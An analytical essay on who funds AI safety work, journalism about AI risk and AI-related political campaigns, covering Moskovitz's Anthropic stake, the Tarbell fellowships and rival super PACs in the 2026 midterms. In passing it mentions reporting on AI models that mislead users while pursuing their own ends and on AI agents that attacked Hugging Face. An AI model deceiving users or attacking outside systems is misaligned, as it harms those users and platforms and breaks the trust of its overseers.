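Moskovitz and Tuna have supported both OpenAI and Anthropic, in different ways. In 2017 their foundation granted $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with them, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Neither the couple nor their foundation has a stake in OpenAI, so the grant gave them no financial reason to want OpenAI to succeed. Critics within AI safety object to the grant because it may have helped OpenAI speed up AI development. Campos and Schiff also give the reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised money slightly earlier or from other backers, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its safety work. Both sides are guessing about what would have happened without the grant.

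In 2021 Moskovitz invested in the Anthropic funding round that Tallinn led. Tuna told Forbes India that this was "before it was obvious that these [AI] labs would make money", which is good evidence that greed wasn't the motive. But the stake became a conflict of interest as Anthropic grew. Until early 2025 Moskovitz could profit personally from Anthropic while he was also the main funder of researchers who studied the dangers of its products.

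The couple then moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said this was to put any "significant financial return" back into philanthropy and to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit," Moskovitz wrote, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

The philanthropic interest remains. Forbes valued the stake at about $500 million in November 2025, and if Anthropic's value doubled, the couple would have another $500 million to give away, more than Coefficient's entire AI commitment for 2025. Grantees and Coefficient's staff would have reason to welcome a high share price, even though none of them owned shares.

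How much this matters depends on the size of the stake. At $500 million, it was a little over 2% of the couple's $21 billion. But Protos reports that Forbes later put the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth as much as $7.7 billion at May's valuation of $965 billion. That would be about a quarter of what they have to give, if their other assets had kept their value.

The stake became a public controversy on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators into AI companies. The Substack writer Kevin Bass accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to raise the value of Moskovitz's shares, which helped pay for METR, one of those evaluators. His post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos repeated the allegations but said it had not evaluated whether they were true.

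The accusation is partly accurate. Moskovitz's nonprofit holds Anthropic shares, and Good Ventures is Coefficient's largest funder. Berger correctly replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient, but Coefficient advises the couple on where to give, so money from the shares could still reach the same grantees. Bass has no evidence that any of this changed METR's findings. METR says it has never accepted payment for assessing a company, though AI companies give it free use of their models for testing.

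Redwood raises a similar question, because Moskovitz's nonprofit owns shares in OpenAI's main rival and a damaging report on OpenAI could in principle make those shares more valuable. There is little reason to suspect the findings, since OpenAI itself chose Redwood and METR was also investigating. But reporters who call Redwood independent should still mention the connection.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grantmakers to list relationships and investments that might bias them, and to update the list at least once a year. Lawyers can bring in an independent reviewer or remove the grantmaker from the case. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. The published summary covers Coefficient's team but not its donors' investments, although a donor's shares may be worth thousands of times more than a grantmaker's.

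The couple could easily disclose more. Forbes didn't name the nonprofit vehicle, and Good Ventures' latest tax filing groups private investments under general headings without mentioning Anthropic. The couple could publish the vehicle's name, the size of the stake, who votes the shares and when they plan to sell. Selling would end the conflict, but it would also leave less money for grants if the shares kept rising.

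### Checking a total of $2.879 billion

Critics often add up the donors' money to suggest that public fear of AI is artificial. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that distrust of AI had been manufactured. She had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Her total was half a billion dollars in *2023*, a Techdirt article about that year's "AI panic", and had reached $2.879 billion by October 2026.

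The new total of $2.8786 billion is the correct sum of its five parts: $2.034 billion, $486.2 million, $216 million, $112.4 million and $30 million. Funding totals can combine several kinds of money, which is a harder problem than checking the sum. The table gives an example of each kind, and its figure for money spent comes from the tax filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

| Kind of money | Example | Risk in adding it up |
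|---|---|---|
| Projected | $20–40 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 | The donor may give less, or give later |
| Committed | Coefficient's $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Some payments are years away |
| Transferred | Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute | The same money may appear again when somebody passes it on |
| Spent | The institute's $17.4 million of expenses in 2024 | Low, unless the total also includes the gift that paid for it |

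The $2.034 billion must be mostly Coefficient's money, since no other donor in the field has given on that scale. Coefficient's own record up to the end of August 2026 supports at least $1.201 billion of it: $330 million by 2023, $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026. That leaves $833 million unexplained, or 29% of Weiss-Blatt's total. Some of this could be commitments from other months of 2026, or policy grants that Coefficient's annual figures leave out. The rest would be a projection for a year that hadn't finished.

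The Future of Life Institute's accounts show how the same money could be counted twice. The institute says it did little fundraising in 2025 and covered the gap between its income and spending from funds that work like an endowment. But its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* list $45.2 million in contributions that year and only $5.7 million in total assets at the end of it. The most likely explanation is that a related organisation holds what remains of Buterin's gift and contributes some of it each year. If so, adding those contributions to the original gift would overstate the total.

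So $2.879 billion is a reasonable estimate of the scale of the funding, but it shouldn't be reported as money that campaigners have spent. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reproduces a much less reliable total from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, which claimed that a network centred on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion.

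The first figure is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's records. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in total, and the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health. The second figure equals Transformer's February estimate of the Anthropic founders' pledges, which could go to any charity.

Even the $2.879 billion is small beside the money going into AI. Venture capitalists put $258.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, according to *The AI Race* (2026), a personal website that compiles industry figures. Weiss-Blatt's total, which covers more than a decade, is 1.1% of that. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which matches the total roughly every 16 days. Both comparisons are rough, because AI companies also spend money on things like marketing, and revenue isn't spending.

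These comparisons answer the claim that AI safety research is overfunded. They don't fully answer Sacks's complaint, which is about persuasion, because a few million dollars can pay for a lot of it. But much of the total went to other work. In 2025, $157 million of Coefficient's $351 million went to technical AI safety research, which very few voters read. Testing Sacks's claim would require separating the grants for campaigns and media from the rest and then showing that those grants changed opinion.

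### Does concentrated money narrow the field?

Campos and Schiff write that it's "difficult to overstate" the importance of Open Philanthropy's money, which let the funder express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels. An AI safety group can't count catastrophes that didn't happen the way a malaria charity can count the children who survive, so its funder has to judge it by whether its plan sounds right. If the largest funder has the wrong theory, it may not find out for years, and groups with a better theory may have closed by then.

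Donors' social ties may also protect AI companies. Campos and Schiff compare these ties to close friendships between environmental activists and oil executives. They think the ties may make the field's core organisations less able to fund work that looks too hostile to industry leaders. They present this as a risk and don't identify a grant that a funder refused for that reason.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says Coefficient does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a funder might also turn down PauseAI because it thinks a pause is unachievable or that protests don't work. Open Philanthropy did help sustain MIRI, whose leaders want to shut AI development down. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Elmore's accusation and disclosed the funding in the same article.

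These examples show that Coefficient tolerates some criticism, but they can't show what people decided not to propose. Comparing the applications Coefficient accepts and rejects would give better evidence, because it could show whether plans that would cost AI companies money are rejected more often than others of similar quality.

The new Anthropic donors could make the problem worse. Karnofsky has observed that many of the company's employees have close social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a reviewer could meet that rule and still hope for a gift from an Anthropic employee.

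In reply, Berger told Smith that groups like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", that governments move more slowly and have struggled to keep AI safety staff, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Berger has an obvious interest in saying so, but the history supports him. When Open Philanthropy began funding this work in 2015, very few philanthropists took it seriously. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme. MATS had five fellows in its first class and now trains about 100 people at a time. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

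Campos and Schiff describe a test for such claims that is popular with the donors themselves. Suppose Alice gets a grant and makes a discovery. If ten other teams were pursuing the same idea, her grant achieved little, because somebody would soon have made the discovery anyway. By this standard, Open Philanthropy's early grants probably achieved a lot, since there were hardly any other teams or funders.

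Berger's argument is weaker today by the same test. Several governments now have AI safety institutes, and Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if spending follows one widely shared projection. If others would now fund Redwood, Coefficient can no longer justify its dominance by saying that nobody else will.

The most likely new donors, however, made their money from AI. Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of leading AI systems is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A serious accident at Anthropic could lower its share price, leaving less money for outside investigators when the public needed them most. Donors could reduce this risk by selling shares early and giving grantees several years' funding in advance, or an endowment like Buterin's. An endowed group would be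 freer to criticise its donor, but it would also have less reason to heed criticism of its own work.

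## Who pays for journalism and online video about AI risk

Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest funders of AI safety groups, also pay for journalism about AI. Much of that money goes through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a San Francisco nonprofit that pays reporters' salaries and gives grants to newsrooms. AI companies put money into journalism as well, and their largest payments are many times Tarbell's whole budget.

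Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million in gifts to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient gave 89% of this ($23.1 million) and Tallinn 8%. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), a hostile account of Tarbell's influence, repeats a much lower figure for Coefficient's gifts, just over $4.7 million, which Fox News published in August. Coefficient probably made or announced a large grant between the two counts.

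Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the source of the details above about the attack on Sam Altman's house and of an estimate of the Anthropic founders' pledges. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Transformer as a Tarbell project, and Transformer's ethics page names Coefficient as its main funder. These ties are relevant to judging its reporting on AI safety groups.

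### From application to article

A reporting fellowship is a temporary newsroom job that an outside organisation pays for. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, applicants for the 2027–28 class take a work test, then interview with Tarbell and later with newsrooms. Fellows start a full-time remote course in AI and journalism in June, with guest lectures and graded assignments, and attend a week-long summit in August. They work as reporters from September to May, and some may stay for another year. Tarbell offers $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience.

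The host newsroom's editors supervise the work. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company, Vox Media, confirmed this to Semafor's media editor for *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). Tarbell also asks newsrooms to disclose its support (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*), but newsrooms decide whether to do so. In August 2026, Briceno (2026) reported for Fox News in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* that TIME and The Verge were not telling readers about the funding. The Dispatch discloses it in its fellow's author biography.

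The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Hosts have included The Guardian, Bloomberg, MIT Technology Review and the Los Angeles Times, and the current class has reporters at CNBC, NPR and Scientific American. A placement can also become a permanent job. The newsletter Understanding AI told subscribers in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* that their money was now paying the salary of Kai Williams, its former Tarbell fellow.

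### The NBC News dispute

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal demands of nonprofits that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow. One of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell, and the article did not mention the connection.

OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, it objected to who had paid the reporter, not to the reporting. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor about the complaint.

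OpenAI was right about the disclosure, though it had an obvious interest in discrediting the story. A reporter was covering a company's treatment of its critics while one of those critics helped fund the reporter's salary. The institute's $150,000 is only about 0.6% of everything Tarbell has received, though it was a larger share of the budget at the time. NBC could have disclosed this in one sentence on the day of publication and let readers judge. Instead, it added the sentence later without drawing attention to it, which left most people who had already read the article unaware of the connection.

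Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor that Tarbell keeps "a strict firewall between our funding and our fellows' editorial output" and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He found it telling that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. His response is a reasonable defence of the story, but it doesn't explain why readers learned about the funding only after OpenAI complained.

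Accelerationists objected to the arrangement, arguing that newsrooms were accepting free labour and tilting their coverage towards one ideology. The labour is cheap for the host. The Washington Examiner pointed out that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs.

Other fellowships make the newsroom pay part of the fellow's salary, which gives editors a reason to ask whether they would have hired the reporter anyway. Kent Reporter's *More details, and friction, around Washington news fellowship* (2026) describes one in Washington State in which newsrooms pay half the salary in the first year, 66% in the second and 80% in the third. The owner of a small newspaper there complained that the required $62,000 salary was far above local pay, so sharing the cost could shut out the newsrooms that need help most.

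Tani thought the fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", including some that were positive about AI and others that were critical of OpenAI and Anthropic. But he suggested that editors "may want to think twice" about journalists paid by an outside organisation with an ideological point of view, when trust in the media was at a record low. He also disclosed that Semafor had taken a Tarbell fellow itself and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

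Tani had trouble finding anyone neutral to ask. A leading thinker on media ethics declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved. Coefficient's spokesperson told Semafor that Coefficient had no part in coverage decisions. The spokesperson was a former executive editor of Time, which had hosted four of the fellows.

### What a firewall cannot stop

An editorial firewall is a rule that keeps a funder from influencing what journalists cover or write. Many nonprofit newsrooms copy the Institute for Nonprofit News's wording. Retraction Watch, for example, uses it in *Our Editorial Independence Policy*, promising to keep full authority over its content and give funders no right to review it. Crosson told Semafor that Tarbell has two firewalls, one between its donors and its own work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. If both hold, Dustin Moskovitz cannot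 have a paragraph removed from those newsrooms' stories.

Tarbell makes its most important choices when it selects its fellows, before they write anything. It says it selects people for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But when it recruited the 2025 class on the Effective Altruism Forum, it described its ideal applicants as concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. In the next year's notice, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, it asked instead for people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". It still gave the forum's readers a political reason to apply, saying that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals".

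The choice of fellows can change coverage even if every fellow is honest, every editor is independent and nobody breaches a firewall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Tarbell has 16 places and two groups of equally good reporters to choose from. The first group writes about AI's dangers in 60% of its articles and the second in 30%. If Tarbell takes eight from each, 45% of the class's articles will be about dangers. If it takes 14 from the first group and two from the second, the share rises to 56%. The newsrooms' own interviews offer some protection, because an editor can turn down a candidate who seems to be a campaigner, but editors can only choose among the people Tarbell sends them.

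Funders also choose topics. Tarbell gives reporters grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for single projects, and Otoibhi, in *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting*, lists the six subjects it wanted in the summer of 2026:

- the leading AI companies
- policy and politics
- explainers and analysis
- government and military use
- work and employment
- China

In October, Tarbell announced a much larger fund, worth at least $10 million by the end of 2027, for newsrooms and new media ventures. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, lists similar priorities for the fund and adds AI's "transformative potential". Neither list mentions extinction, and a reporter who thought that risk absurd could find a topic to write about on both.

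The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* argues that choosing which proposals get money is itself editorial power, exercised "before a single word has been published." A panel scores the applications, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. The argument about editorial power is the best criticism of Tarbell, and it applies to every foundation that pays for reporting on a chosen subject. The Dossier weakens its case by adding that readers have "no way of knowing" why a story exists, because its own article opens with the disclosure line that appears at the end of such stories. A fairer criticism is that the line names only Tarbell, so a reader would have to look up Tarbell's donors to learn about Moskovitz, and then his investments to learn about the Anthropic shares.

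The panel's independence is also open to question. Creative Writing News describes the judges as an independent group of experienced journalists, but one of them was Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer for Tarbell. Another was Casey Newton, whose new show later received one of the first grants from the $10 million fund, a separate programme. There is no sign that Newton judged his own application.

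Stories about the funders would be the hardest to fund this way. Abu-Fadel reports that Tarbell wants to know how AI companies and political groups aligned with them influence American politics. Coefficient and the groups it supports also try to influence politics, but a journalist who wanted to investigate them would be asking for help from Tarbell, which gets most of its money from Coefficient. Some journalists would probably never ask, even though Tarbell might well agree to help.

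In November 2026 the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, released a conflict-of-interest toolkit for foundations whose donors, board members or staff have ties to organisations that their grantees cover. It includes a policy that funders can adapt, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*. The toolkit applies to Coefficient because Moskovitz has a stake in Anthropic.

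### Whether the articles lean

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of what Tarbell's fellows write. The closest thing is the Washington Examiner's review of articles by the 2025 class, which found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. The review gives no totals and doesn't compare the fellows with AI reporters with no connection to Tarbell, who were also writing about regulation that year.

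The newspaper's examples don't fit its theory well. It lists stories about chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. These are present harms, which AI ethics researchers complain that effective altruists neglect. Only the stories about models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends come close to catastrophic AI risk. The examples suggest that fellows write critically about AI, but not that they spread their donors' fear of catastrophe.

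Evidence in the fellows' favour is just as thin. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research, wrote that Tarbell's reporters had usually read the paper they were asking about and made fewer factual errors than other journalists he had dealt with. He wrote this to explain why he had recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, and he is the kind of source its fellows often call.

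In November 2026 critics found a new example in the coverage of Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a woman whom The Wall Street Journal had linked to Chinese intelligence. Within two weeks the Journal had retreated from key parts of its reporting and Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang. Kevin Bass, who had earlier attacked METR's funding, counted 16 pieces about the affair by seven current Tarbell fellows and four by a former one. Bass saw a motive in Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, because Huang was a prominent opponent of the company on AI risk and chip exports.

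That is two or three pieces per fellow about one of the biggest business stories of the year. Bass would need to show that fellows wrote more about it than colleagues on the same desks, or treated Huang more harshly. Freedom Bunker, which promotes his findings, concedes that The New York Times broke the story and that no record connects a grant to any article. Criticism of Transformer is more justified. Its editor called for Huang's resignation three days before Huang resigned, in a post with no note about funding. Transformer promises disclosure when it reports on its funders, and Nvidia isn't one. But the post attacked a critic of Anthropic, and readers would have wanted to know about the main funder's link to Anthropic.

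A proper study would mix fellows' articles with those of other AI reporters at the same newsrooms. Coders would then record each article's tone, the risks it mentions and the people it quotes, without knowing which articles were by fellows. Including articles from before each fellow arrived would help show whether the newsroom already wanted that kind of coverage.

### Money from AI companies

OpenAI, whose complaint started the argument about Tarbell, also pays for journalism. In 2024 it and Microsoft funded a $10 million programme at the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news and owns The Philadelphia Inquirer. Nieman Lab reports that each company committed $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits for its own software and computing services. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*, each participating newsroom got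 $500,000 to hire an AI specialist for two years.

These specialists are also called fellows, but instead of reporting the news they build tools, such as a chatbot that searches the Inquirer's archive and software that helps The Seattle Times sell advertising. The programme gives the companies no access to the newspapers' archives. OpenAI has since pledged another $10 million, again half of it in credits, and *OpenAI Commits $10 Million to Lenfest AI Program* (Blake, 2026) reports that local television stations can now apply. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and newsrooms may become paying customers when the credits run out.

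OpenAI also supports journalism education. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was giving more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions to students and staff at two American journalism schools, Newmark and Medill. In 2023 it helped start a journalism ethics programme at New York University. This support doesn't require anyone to write favourably about OpenAI, but students who learn to report with ChatGPT may come to see it mainly as a useful tool, which is one side of the disagreement about what AI is.

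Licensing deals, in which AI companies pay to use publishers' articles, involve far more money. The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* puts News Corp's deal with OpenAI at up to $250 million over five years, and Axel Springer's at about $13 million a year for three years. At the maximum, News Corp would receive in just over six months as much as Tarbell has received in its history. Google has signed up more than 400 publications, including CNN. TheWrap's *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* reports that neither CNN nor Google would reveal the price or say whether the deal covers training AI models.

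| Money | What it pays for | Size | What the public can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell fellowships | Reporters who cover AI | $75,000–135,000 per fellow in the next class | Donors above $10,000; newsrooms decide what to tell readers |
| Tarbell newsroom fund | Reporting teams and shows | At least $10 million by the end of 2027 | The first two recipients and their grants |
| Lenfest programme | AI specialists and software | $10 million, then $10 million more from OpenAI | Totals, and the first newsrooms and their projects |
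| Journalism schools | ChatGPT subscriptions | More than 400 | The number, but not the value |
| Licensing deals | The right to use articles | Up to $250 million for News Corp | Often only that a deal exists |

Publishers give up something valuable in return for licensing money, so it isn't a gift. The Contrarian still sees a conflict of interest, since newsrooms may come to depend on the industry they cover. That dependence may grow as publishers try to replace income lost with search traffic. TheWrap reports that page views from Google searches fell by 34% in a year at the sites that the analytics firm Chartbeat measures.

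The Contrarian doesn't name a story that a publisher softened to protect a deal, and publications with financial ties to OpenAI have run critical stories about it. The New Yorker published its investigation of Altman despite its publisher's deal with OpenAI. The Inquirer received OpenAI's money through Lenfest and still told readers that OpenAI's developers had missed their agents' attack on Hugging Face. These examples don't show how many critical stories editors decided against running.

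Reporters usually have some distance from licensing deals because the money goes to their employer. That could change at Reuters, where journalists now want a share, as Shah (2026) reports in *Reuters Sells Its Stories to AI Companies*. They have a fair claim to be paid for their work, but if they get a share, those who cover AI would have a personal financial interest in AI companies continuing to pay.

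Some newsrooms take money from both sides. The Verge has hosted several Tarbell fellows, and its publisher, Vox Media, has a licensing deal with OpenAI. A reader of a Verge article about OpenAI would need to know about both arrangements, and mentioning only one could mislead more than mentioning neither.

### Paid shows and paid creators

Tarbell now funds video too. It gave $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly show that Newton and Kevin Roose make with NPR, and $250,000 to an NPR reporting team that covers power and influence. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered when it previously worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer.

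The show discloses who supports it. Two November episodes ended with thanks to Tarbell and two other funders, and Newton mentioned on air that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The same episodes opened with advertisements for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that promotes careers in AI safety and whose largest funder is Coefficient. Listeners might not know that much of the money behind Tarbell and 80,000 Hours came from the same source.

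Five of the first 11 episodes covered Huang. In one of them, Roose said that the affair "might be the most significant intelligence operation since the Cold War". Twelve days later, the Journal conceded that the woman's links to Chinese intelligence might be only circumstantial. Roose exaggerated, but someone commenting on breaking news twice a week could have made the same mistake with any sponsor.

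Sponsors also approach individual creators, who usually have no newsroom behind them. The Center for AI Safety has offered grants to people who make videos, and an industry-backed group reportedly offered $5,000 for a single TikTok video. In September 2026, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder described an offer she had refused. Accounts like hers are useful because viewers rarely hear about refusals, but creators who turn down money in public also gain a reputation for independence. A reported offer is weaker evidence than a payment. The $5,000 offer is some evidence of what one group was willing to spend, but not of how many people accepted or what they told their viewers.

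The price is close to what Tarbell might be paying per episode of *Machine Gods*, which would be about $4,600 if its grant covered a year of twice-weekly episodes. But Roose and Newton would keep the money whether an episode was alarming or reassuring, while a sponsor who buys one video can decide whether to buy another after seeing the first. A fellow at NBC also has an editor who can reject a weak story, whereas most creators edit themselves, so their viewers have to trust that the sponsor didn't approve the script.

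## Campaign money and organised messaging on both sides

Donors who want to change US policy on AI have more direct routes than funding journalism. They can pay for staff in congressional offices, hire lobbyists, fund election advertising or support nonprofits that campaign on an issue. AI safety advocates and opponents of strict regulation both use these routes, some of which let donors stay anonymous.

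| Channel | What the money buys | What the public can see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded fellows | Temporary staff for a congressional office or agency | In the Senate, who pays a fellow who stays more than four weeks | The donors behind the programme that pays |
| Lobbying | Meetings with lawmakers and officials | The client, the subjects and the approximate cost, every quarter | Which politicians the lobbyists met and what they asked for |
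| Super PACs | Election advertising | Donors and spending | The origin of money that arrives through a nonprofit |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofits | Issue campaigns, polls, events and some election spending | An annual tax return with total income and some large payments | Donors |

If somebody gives $1 million to a super PAC, the public can look up the donor's name. But if the donor gives it to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that passes it on, the super PAC's filing names only the nonprofit. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without revealing where their money comes from.

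### Fellows in congressional offices

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was funding AI policy staff in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays for fellows with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would lead lawmakers to focus more on catastrophic risk and less on present harms, and to favour rules that suited the leading AI companies.

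That December Politico described a similar arrangement on the industry side, in which Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Both programmes give busy offices expertise they might otherwise lack. But the fellows' work is harder to scrutinise than donor-funded journalism, because anyone can read and criticise an article, but the public rarely learns who drafted a clause in a bill.

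There is little evidence of how much influence the fellows had. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) discusses the AI roadmap that a group of senators published seven months after Politico's first report. The roadmap had a section on safeguarding against AI risks, but drew attention mostly for its focus on innovation. That focus is hard to reconcile with the idea that one group of donors had captured the Senate, although fellows may have influenced the section on risk.

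### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future was the first big super PAC devoted to AI. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 as a $100 million network that would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Public First, led by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, started a few months later to counter it.

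Each of the two networks has one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws | Stronger safeguards and more transparency from AI companies |
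| Super PACs | Think Big (Democrats), American Mission (Republicans) | Jobs and Democracy (Democrats), Defending Our Values (Republicans) |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
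| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Money from the AI industry funds both sides, so it is misleading to describe the contest as "industry against safety". Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders as parts of the same influence operation. It counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders to both networks and similar groups.

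Leading the Future depends on very few donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online tracker, put the network's receipts at $80.8 million in late November 2026. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of that, or 93%.

Other totals for the network vary because reporters count different things. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, the network reported raising $125 million in the second half of 2025, including money for nonprofits. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) attributes the same figure to official filings. But Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that the lead super PAC's filings listed only about $76 million in receipts by mid-October 2026. Much of the difference is probably money for the nonprofit, and some may be pledges.

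Spending is just as easy to overstate. By mid-October the lead super PAC had paid out $52 million, but $47 million of this went to other committees. Adding the advertisements those committees then bought to the $52 million would count the same money twice. Citation Needed found $37.3 million in direct election spending by the network. The table's figure of $54 million may be higher because it includes running costs and other payments.

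The safety side's totals have similar problems. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in mid-October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections. Three weeks later, Public First alone claimed $63 million. The two counts probably cover different things, since neither network spent much on the general election.

The $48 million included money from Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers that opposes candidates supported by the AI industry. It had raised $11.7 million through a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, the group spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, who both lost. Some Democrats complained that attacking members of their party could help elect Republicans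 who were less likely to regulate AI.

### What the money achieved

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how this inflates a success rate, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

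The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI regulation law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, so the group that spent less got the result it wanted, though voters also had many other reasons for their choice.

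Leading the Future lost support because of the victory. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that after OpenAI employees protested, Brockman told them he had no plans to give the network a second $25 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the lead super PAC had received no new donations from July to September, and that another donor, Ron Conway, regretted giving. They also noted that Lasher had since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient and which took some credit for provoking the protests, so they had an interest in portraying Leading the Future as declining. But the filings support their reporting on donations.

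In November the network's largest expenditure was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler note in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. The network also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then supported the kind of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

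Public First helped elect Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes the group's claim that the results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". That is an overstatement, because most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including some of Public First's, in an election that went badly for Republicans almost everywhere. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, about four times as much as the two networks combined. He both warns about AI and sells it, so adding his money to either side's total would be arbitrary.

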